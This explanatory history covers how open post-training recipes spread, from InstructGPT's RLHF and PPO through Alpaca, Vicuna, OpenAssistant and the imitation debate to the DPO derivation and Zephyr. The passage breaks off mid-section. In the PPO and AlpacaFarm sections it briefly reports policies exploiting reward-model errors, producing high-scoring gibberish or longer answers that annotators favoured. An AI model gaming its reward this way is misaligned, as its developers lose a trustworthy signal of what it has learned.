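# How open post-training recipes shaped which alignment methods became standard

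## What is post-training, and what was public about it in 2022?

Post-training is the training that turns a pretrained language model into a usable assistant. Pretraining adjusts a neural network's parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training makes the model respond to requests by training it further on example answers, comparisons between answers, or problems with checkable solutions.

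Frontier labs, usually meaning OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, worked out much of this practice in-house. Since 2023, universities, nonprofits and some companies have also published complete pipelines that others can rerun. Three methods spread through these releases. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Rejection sampling draws several answers from a model, keeps the best and fine-tunes on them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. This account starts in 2022 because judging what the public pipelines added requires knowing what outsiders could already do before they appeared.

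The term "post-training" is newer than the practice. According to Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, the term began inside OpenAI and became widely known with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Nathan Lambert has built open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). He wrote much of the existing history of post-training and co-wrote several of the recipes in it, so his account needs checking against technical reports and other people's work.

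### One prompt, two models

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of the company's base model GPT-3. The announcement showed how both models responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then with similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's answer began, "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw."

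GPT-3's reply is useless, but it is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page a line like that prompt could easily appear in a list of exercises, with more exercises below it. Users could get better results from GPT-3 by writing a few worked examples into the prompt, so the demonstration somewhat exaggerates the gap. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and to those of GPT-3 with worked examples in 71 percent.

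Much of a post-trained model's knowledge is already in the base model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, a treaty on plant varieties and facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, Ai2's post-trained model from the Llama 3.1 family, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. OpenAI described its own post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts.

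Post-training can improve a model's performance as well as its style. Lambert reports that when Ai2 released a second version of its small model OLMoE Instruct, with new post-training and mostly unchanged pretraining, the average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. He also limits the "unlocking" view to fairly light recipes, and doubts that it describes frontier models whose training now uses large amounts of computing power for reinforcement learning.

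### The three steps of InstructGPT

The InstructGPT paper followed in March 2022. Researchers had already used human comparisons to train Atari-playing agents in 2017 and summarization models in 2020. OpenAI applied the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to the varied requests of paying customers, who mostly wanted the model to write text, answer questions or suggest ideas.

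For **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, most of them also written by contractors, because few customers sent instructions to a model that could not follow them. SFT uses the same next-token prediction objective as pretraining, but on different data. It teaches the model the form of an answer, but not which of two plausible answers is better.

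**The reward model.** Comparisons supply that information. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models. Each ranking yields preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explained in December 2022 that developers prefer rankings to direct scores because people use a scoring scale differently, which makes the scores noisy.

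The reward model is itself a language model, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write its training loss in the form that has since become usual:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(R_\psi(x,y_c) - R_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. $R_\psi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\psi$, gives to answer $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability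 is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI shifted them so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The scores only estimate what a particular group of people would choose. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of contractors represented in their training data 72 percent of the time, and those of other contractors 70 percent of the time. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

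**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Ivison and colleagues state the goal as follows:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_\pi,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_\psi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, called the policy, and $\theta$ is its parameters. $\mathcal{D}_\pi$ is a set of prompts, and $y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy generates the answer $y$ to prompt $x$, so the first term is the expected reward. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the one produced by SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid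 x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Without that penalty, the policy can drift into gibberish that scores well, as Hugging Face warned, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and the policy can exploit its errors. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. Suppose that every token of a 200-token answer has become 10 percent more likely than under the reference model. The penalty is then $0.02 \times 200 \times \ln 1.1$, or about 0.38 points. By the logistic function above, people would prefer an answer with a 0.38-point lead 59 percent of the time, so even this slight drift has to produce a visible improvement to offset the penalty.

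OpenAI pursued this goal with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO makes tokens more likely when they come from answers that beat the estimate and less likely when they come from answers that fall short. It also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update (20 percent in OpenAI's case), which keeps a single batch from badly damaging the model. This stage needs only about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, but it requires four networks: the policy, reference model, reward model and value model.

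As a side effect, PPO made the model worse on some academic benchmarks, a loss Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took less than 2 percent of the computing power OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Recipes have changed a great deal since then. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a move in 2026 towards training many specialist models and merging them into one.

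### What an outsider could use

At the end of 2022, an outsider could learn the method in detail but could not reproduce it. The table draws on the InstructGPT paper, the Hugging Face survey of tools and data from December 2022, and the code repository *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* (trlX).

| Ingredient | Public by the end of 2022 | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Models such as OPT-6.7B, GPT-NeoX-20B and Flan-T5-XXL | Weights of GPT-3 and InstructGPT |
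| Demonstrations | Dataset sizes and invented sample prompts | The contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts |
| Comparisons | One large general dataset, from Anthropic, and a few small ones for single tasks | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model |
| Labelling instructions | Those for the final evaluation | Those for the training data |
| Code | OpenAI's code from 2019; the libraries TRL, trlX and RL4LMs | The code that trained InstructGPT |
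| Settings | Learning rates, batch sizes, $\beta$ and PPO's limits, all for GPT-3 | Tested settings for a general assistant built on a public model |

The row on labelling instructions can mislead because the guidelines OpenAI published were the ones for its final evaluation. They told contractors that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. When labelling the training data, contractors had instead put helpfulness to the user first. A group that copied the published guidelines would have collected a different kind of data from the kind that produced InstructGPT.

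The paper also did not fully describe the product. Customers could use GPT-3 only through a paid interface (Fortune, 2022), and the InstructGPT models OpenAI offered there were updated versions of the ones in the paper. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the company trained them by a "similar but slightly different" method, which it said it would describe later.

Money was also an obstacle. Hugging Face estimated that reward models were usually trained on about 50,000 labelled preferences, and that even this many probably cost more than academic labs could afford. Lambert says open groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Software was less of a problem, since three libraries already offered PPO for language models. But their users had little guidance. Lambert and his Hugging Face co-authors wrote that nobody had thoroughly explored the design choices.

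### Open weights, open recipes and the people behind them

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters. Outsiders can then run it and train it further, but the weights don't show how the developer made it. An open recipe is a post-training pipeline published with its data, code and settings so that others can repeat it. Meta released Llama 2 with open weights in 2023 but did not release the human preference data used to train the chat version. Ai2 then built Tülu 2 on Llama 2 and released the post-training data and code along with the new weights. Tülu 2 is therefore an open recipe, but nobody outside Meta can repeat the pretraining of the model it starts from.

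For research the recipe matters more, because it allows controlled comparisons. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 separately on 14 preference datasets and ran the same tests on each resulting model. Only OpenAI could have done such an experiment with InstructGPT. A method that comes with working code and data can also become the baseline for other people's papers, which rarely happens with a method known only from a description.

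The label "academic", which people often give this work, is only partly accurate. The University of Washington took part in the Tülu research, but the project's main sponsor, Ai2, is a nonprofit research institute with its own engineers and computing budget. Hugging Face, which maintains TRL and released the Zephyr models, is a company that hosts models and datasets. NVIDIA, which published the Nemotron models, sells the chips that much of the industry uses for training. All of these groups are willing to publish their work, but their budgets differ widely.

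### Two meanings of "alignment"

OpenAI called InstructGPT an advance in alignment. Researchers use "alignment" to mean either that a model does what its user intends or that it is safe and well-intentioned, which can require it to refuse what the user intends. Both meanings appear in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), a news report on the release. The reporter explained "aligned" AI as more honest and less toxic or biased, while Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described systems that follow their operators' intentions, "stated and unstated".

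For an ordinary request the two properties coincide. They conflict when someone asks for something harmful, and there Ouyang and colleagues prioritized following the user's request during training and left refusals to later work. They write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, they follow an instruction even if that could do harm. Because InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, its output was less toxic than GPT-3's when it was told to be respectful and much more toxic when it was explicitly told to be toxic.

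Even "the user's intent" is a simplification, because the contractors who judged the answers had not sent the prompts and had to guess what the senders wanted. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases. The paper acknowledges this and claims only that the model was fitted to the preferences of a specific group.

The open recipes used the same method and mostly kept the emphasis on intent. Ai2's choice of tests gives some idea of this emphasis. Ivison and colleagues compared their models on 11 benchmarks. Eight measure knowledge, reasoning, coding or instruction following, and one measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The other two concern safety. ToxiGen covers toxic text, and XSTest was designed largely to catch models that refuse harmless requests. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model would deceive its user or pursue aims of its own.

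## What did the first public pipelines do, and why did most stop at imitation?

At the end of 2022, outsiders mainly lacked InstructGPT's human data, which consisted of demonstrations and rankings. Several groups soon found a cheap substitute for the demonstrations by having a language model write them. Rankings, and the skill to train a model against them, were harder to get, so most public pipelines of the next six months ended after supervised fine-tuning.

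### A model writes its own exercises

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) began with 175 tasks written by the authors and their labmates, each with one worked example. A program showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six from the human list and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and prompted it for more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks, the program had GPT-3 choose the label first and then write an input to match, because when it wrote the input first for a task such as spotting grammar errors, it usually produced correct sentences. A filter removed instructions that closely resembled existing ones, as well as tasks involving pictures or graphs. That left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

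One author checked 200 examples from this data and found 42 percent of the answers unacceptable. Yet fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers on a scale of 100. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 probably learned what a response to an instruction looks like, since before the training it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where an answer should end. It could hardly have learned new facts from its own faulty answers.

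### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023 a Stanford group released *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which kept the procedure but used a different teacher model. The group collected 52,000 demonstrations from text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model much stronger than GPT-3, and used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had just released to researchers. The data cost less than $500 in API fees. Training took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They also warned that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003, and included an example in which it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

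LMSYS, a group of students and faculty from Berkeley and four other institutions, trained *Vicuna* (2023) on real conversations instead of generated exercises. The group gathered about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost about $300. The announcement said Vicuna reached more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's scores for both models' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points in total and ChatGPT scored 693. LMSYS called the test "non-scientific" and said GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code. The group released the code and weights but not the conversations, so Vicuna was not a full open recipe. Other researchers used a copy of ShareGPT data that an anonymous user had uploaded to Hugging Face.

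These projects were cheap partly because OpenAI had already paid for the expensive work. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that text-davinci-003 was the only model in its series that OpenAI had trained with PPO. A group that trained its own model to imitate text-davinci-003's answers could get some of the results of reinforcement learning without doing any.

### Volunteers in place of a model

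OpenAssistant tried to collect the human data itself. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, answered them as the assistant, and ranked competing replies. A message could have several replies, each of which could continue separately, so the conversations form trees. The published dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and more than 10,000 complete trees.

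With both demonstrations and rankings, the project could attempt all three steps of InstructGPT. On a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the version with reinforcement learning had a higher chatbot rating than the fine-tuned one (1068 against 979) but solved fewer programming problems (15 percent against 20). Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the rankings caused these mixed results. OpenAI's contractors had ranked answers from OpenAI's models, whereas the volunteers ranked messages written by other volunteers. A reward model trained on human writing has few examples of the mistakes language models make, which it must penalize during PPO.

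### Did imitation transfer ability?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley challenged the idea that a few hundred dollars could buy something close to ChatGPT. They pooled ShareGPT conversations, exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord servers, and an existing collection of ChatGPT answers, then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on increasing amounts of this text, up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the results with ChatGPT's answers without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 percent of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

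On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, however, the imitation models did no better than the plain base models, and sometimes worse. The team also trained models on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, and the other models scored as follows.

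| LLaMA model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT data | Data resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one narrow skill works far better than copying everything at once. The scoring may exaggerate the contrast because it required an exact match, which favors the short answers in the 6,000 pairs and penalizes a model that has learned to chat. The evidence on style is more direct. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the plain LLaMA model also used one 13 percent of the time, the model with the most imitation data 81 percent, and ChatGPT on a second try 83 percent. In one example, the imitation model explained a reinforcement learning algorithm in the same format as ChatGPT, with an opening, a list and a closing summary, but the explanation was wrong throughout.

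The researchers advised open developers to focus on building better base models. They noted that they had tested only supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT's outputs, and that further training on feedback from a strong model might work better. Hugging Face used that approach later in 2023, when it trained Zephyr with DPO.

Weeks later, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) partly disagreed in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the first Tülu study. They fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on 12 public datasets and ran the same tests on each resulting model. No dataset produced the best model on every test. Training on worked reasoning examples, for instance, raised the score on school mathematics from 14.5 to 40 but produced a model that GPT-4 rarely preferred in open-ended conversation.

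Training on a mixture of human-written data and outputs from OpenAI models produced an average score of 45.2 across six tests, compared with 39.2 for human-written data alone. About 60 percent of that lead comes from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. Scores on AlpacaEval closely tracked the number of different tokens in an answer. On the other five tests, the average lead was 2.9 points. The overall lead probably isn't due entirely to how GPT-4 judges answers, since human judges from Ai2 and the University of Washington also favored the models trained on OpenAI outputs.

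The two teams' results for ShareGPT data are hard to reconcile. In the Tülu study by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on this data raised LLaMA's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from 42.3 to 49.3. Gudibande and colleagues saw no such gain. One likely reason is that they put five solved questions in each MMLU prompt, while the Tülu team put none. Solved questions already show a base model what to do, which leaves less for fine-tuning to add. But this can't explain why the teams' coding results also differ, since neither team gave examples there. Wang and colleagues interpreted the variation between datasets as evidence that imitation can bring large improvements if the data covers enough skills.

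Few disputed the size of the remaining gap. The largest Tülu model, with 65 billion parameters, averaged 56.7 on the six tests, compared with 72.3 for ChatGPT and 86.9 for GPT-4. The base model also mattered a great deal. With identical fine-tuning data, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 38.3, while an OPT model of similar size averaged 22.2.

### Why few groups ran the reinforcement learning step

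The Tülu team said it left out reinforcement learning because open resources for it were still rare. Besides the shortage of data, memory was an obstacle, because PPO needs four networks loaded at once. At two bytes per parameter, four 7-billion-parameter models fill 56 gigabytes before training starts, and the two that PPO updates each need several times their own size in additional memory for gradients and optimizer states. An A100 chip had 40 or 80 gigabytes. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes saving memory by loading one full model and representing the other three as small sets of additional weights.

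PPO is also slow because the model has to generate new answers throughout training, one token at a time, so a 256-token answer requires running the model 256 times. In supervised fine-tuning, the answer already exists and the model can process all its tokens in parallel. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) reports that generation made up about 20 percent of the computation in its pipeline but took most of the time in each training round for a small model.

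PPO's settings were another obstacle. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University and ByteDance wrote that the cost of trial and error kept researchers from attempting this stage. They found that limiting how far the policy could move mattered most for stability, and released code for a steadier variant called PPO-max. Another team reported in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) that training was unstable with batch sizes of 128 and 2,048. Even with its final settings, the team ran PPO from three random starting points and kept the best models. The documentation for a newer library, *OpenRLHF* (2024), still listed eleven adjustments for keeping PPO stable.

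The early libraries spared users the programming but left them with most of these problems. Hugging Face's TRL provided PPO for models in the company's own format. CarperAI, an open research group, extended TRL's code into trlX to handle larger models, and a March 2023 release added support for LLaMA. The trlX paper came out at a conference later that year, according to the bibliography of *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026). Until then, users had to rely on the code and its documentation.

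Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat went further and ran all three InstructGPT steps from one script. Yao and colleagues report that this took 13.6 hours for a 13-billion-parameter model on eight A100s, including 10.8 hours for PPO. On chips with more memory, the PPO step took nine hours and cost about $290. These are the developer's own figures, and the run used a very small reward model of 350 million parameters. The price excludes the cost of collecting preference data and of any failed runs. The team offered sample conversations as evidence of quality, so the release showed that PPO could be run cheaply but not that it improved the model.

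### Simulated annotators

AlpacaFarm, from the Stanford group behind Alpaca, cut the cost of labels by prompting OpenAI models to choose between pairs of answers. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65 percent of the time, about as often as another human did (66 percent). But GPT-4 was too consistent to reproduce what happened with human labels, where models improved for a while and then got worse as they learned to exploit the reward model's errors. With GPT-4's labels, models kept improving the longer they trained. To reproduce the decline, the team used 13 different simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of their choices at random. A thousand of these labels cost $6, compared with about $300 for human ones.

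The team tested whether the simulator ranked training methods in the same order as real people would. Among the models the team trained itself, the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. That made the simulator useful for comparing methods, but not for building a product. Human judges preferred the model PPO started from to text-davinci-003 in 44 percent of comparisons. After PPO training on the noisy simulated labels, that fell slightly to 43 percent, while PPO training on real human labels raised it to 55 percent.

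The same experiment helps explain why so many groups stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised a plain LLaMA model's win rate in the human comparisons from 7 to 44 percent. PPO added another 11 points but took far more work. Part of that gain may reflect length, because PPO made the answers much longer and the annotators tended to prefer long answers.

### The dispute over terms of use

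OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues gave this as one of three reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic research, along with LLaMA's non-commercial license and the lack of adequate safety measures. LMSYS made its demo subject to OpenAI's terms and asked readers to report possible violations. Neither group explained in its announcement whether a free academic model counts as a competitor. Researchers could also collect ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT without using OpenAI's service, and so perhaps without agreeing to its terms. Gudibande and colleagues asked whether the open-source community should keep advancing by "stealing" from companies, and what legal countermeasures those companies could take.

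Researchers carried on while these questions remained open. Of the 12 datasets in the Tülu study, seven contained text from OpenAI models, and Ai2 released models trained on three of them. By August 2023, work that avoided such data had become its own category. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Meta, claimed the best result for a LLaMA-based model among those "not relying on distillation data", meaning data from a stronger model. In early 2025, Lambert wrote in *The state of post-training in 2025*, published on Interconnects, that worry about the terms had faded further and that learning from strong models was now a fundamental part of successful post-training. He develops open recipes and so has a stake in the practice, but the datasets of 2023 support his account of how common it became.

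Relying on proprietary models also limited what researchers could learn from open recipes. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that some scientific questions are hard to answer when the training pipeline includes a proprietary model. Anyone could inspect Alpaca's 52,000 examples, but not the data or training behind text-davinci-003, the model that generated them.

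## Why did direct preference optimization become the default in open recipes?

By mid-2023, open groups could get preference pairs from volunteers or simulated annotators, but few had the GPU memory or experience to train on them with PPO. In May, the Stanford paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced PPO with a loss function that trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. Researchers noticed the method, DPO, at once, but no widely used model was trained with it until Hugging Face released Zephyr in October. Ai2 scaled up Zephyr's recipe in November, and DPO soon became the usual step after supervised fine-tuning.

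### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO. With the KL divergence written out as an average, and $r(x,y)$ standing for any reward function, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization. Writing $r/\beta$ as the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$ then lets both terms share one logarithm:

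$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Over all possible answers these products do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, fixes this:

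$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$, minus $\log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^{*}$, the optimal policy is $\pi^{*}$. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers, each half the time, and one earns 0.1 more reward than the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the better answer $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as often as the other, or 73 percent of the time.

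Researchers knew this solution before DPO but had trouble using it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible answers of exactly ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward function, which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. A preference depends only on the gap between two rewards, and both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^{*}$, and using the same kind of loss as for a reward model, gives

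$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta(x,y_c)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs, and $\Delta_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is an answer's log-ratio. It is positive when the policy gives the answer more often than the reference model does, and negative when it gives it less often.

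For each pair, this loss depends on only four numbers: the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under the policy and under the reference model. Before training, the two models are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose training moves the log-ratio to +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is 0.37 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2-(-1)) = 0.3$. The logistic function converts this to a 57 percent chance that a person prefers the chosen answer, and the loss falls to about 0.554.

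Each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The update is weighted more heavily when the implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.43 in the example above, and it approaches 1 for pairs that the model gets badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

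Because the loss depends only on the margin, training can leave the chosen answer less likely than it was before. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one, for example, also give a margin of 0.3. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows the probability of chosen answers drifting down in this way in a training run on a small Ai2 model.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, although DPO is simpler, the reward implied by its policy can represent any set of preferences that an ordinary reward model could, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. But DPO learns from a fixed set of answers while PPO keeps scoring new ones, and researchers who later compared the two methods had to examine this difference.

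### Four months without a well-known model

Rafailov and colleagues released the DPO paper on May 29, 2023. They tested DPO on movie reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO matched or beat PPO on these tasks, but they left larger models to future work. In his 2024 Stanford talk, *Aligning Open Language Models*, Lambert recalled that everyone read the paper, "but we didn't know what to do with it yet". He said it took four months for a model to prove that DPO worked, and that he and others nearly lost hope in the meantime.

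One cause of the delay was an attempt to save memory. Lambert's team at Hugging Face built an RLHF pipeline on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The loss went down, but weeks passed without anyone training a really good model with it, and Lambert blames LoRA for this. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the Tülu 2 paper, provides some support. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 won 56 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons when trained with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses even less memory, and 74 percent with full fine-tuning. But this experiment covered only the SFT stage.

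Researchers also lacked good preference data and a quick way to measure progress. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two chat benchmarks that use GPT-4 as a judge, appeared in June. UltraFeedback, a large public collection of answers rated by GPT-4, followed in October.

Lambert (2024) also stresses the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. *Life after DPO* credits Zephyr with discovering "weird low learning rates" of around $5\times10^{-7}$. But the DPO paper had already listed a default of $10^{-6}$, only twice as high, so anyone who copied its settings was close to the right value. The discovery probably helped most when people had carried over learning rates from supervised fine-tuning, where Zephyr's own rate was 40 times its DPO rate.

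### Zephyr-7B

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried to train a small model to follow users' intentions without paying for human labels. They started from Mistral 7B, a new base model that was then the strongest of its size.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their first model, trained on the whole set, made capitalization errors and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

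The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each from various models. For every prompt, the team took the answer with GPT-4's highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always picking the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to tell apart. DPO then ran for three passes over the data with $\beta = 0.1$, batches of 32 pairs and a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips. (The paper prints the reward equation without the logarithm of the ratio, but its loss function includes it.)

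MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups on a scale from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times Zephyr's size that Meta had trained with RLHF on human preferences, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94, and GPT-4 scored 8.99.

DPO contributed less to Zephyr's win over Llama 2 Chat than the headline result suggests. Mistral's own chat model, built on the same base model, scored 6.84, and Tunstall and colleagues list it as trained with SFT alone. Category scores published by Ivison and colleagues show that most of Zephyr's lead came from coding and mathematics. Zephyr scored only 5.10 and 4.45 in these categories, compared with GPT-4's 8.60 and 8.10, and Llama 2 Chat scored even lower. But on a separate test of school mathematics, Llama 2 Chat 70B solved 59 percent of the problems and Zephyr solved 28 percent.

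Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways to isolate the effect of each stage, making one pass over the data per stage.

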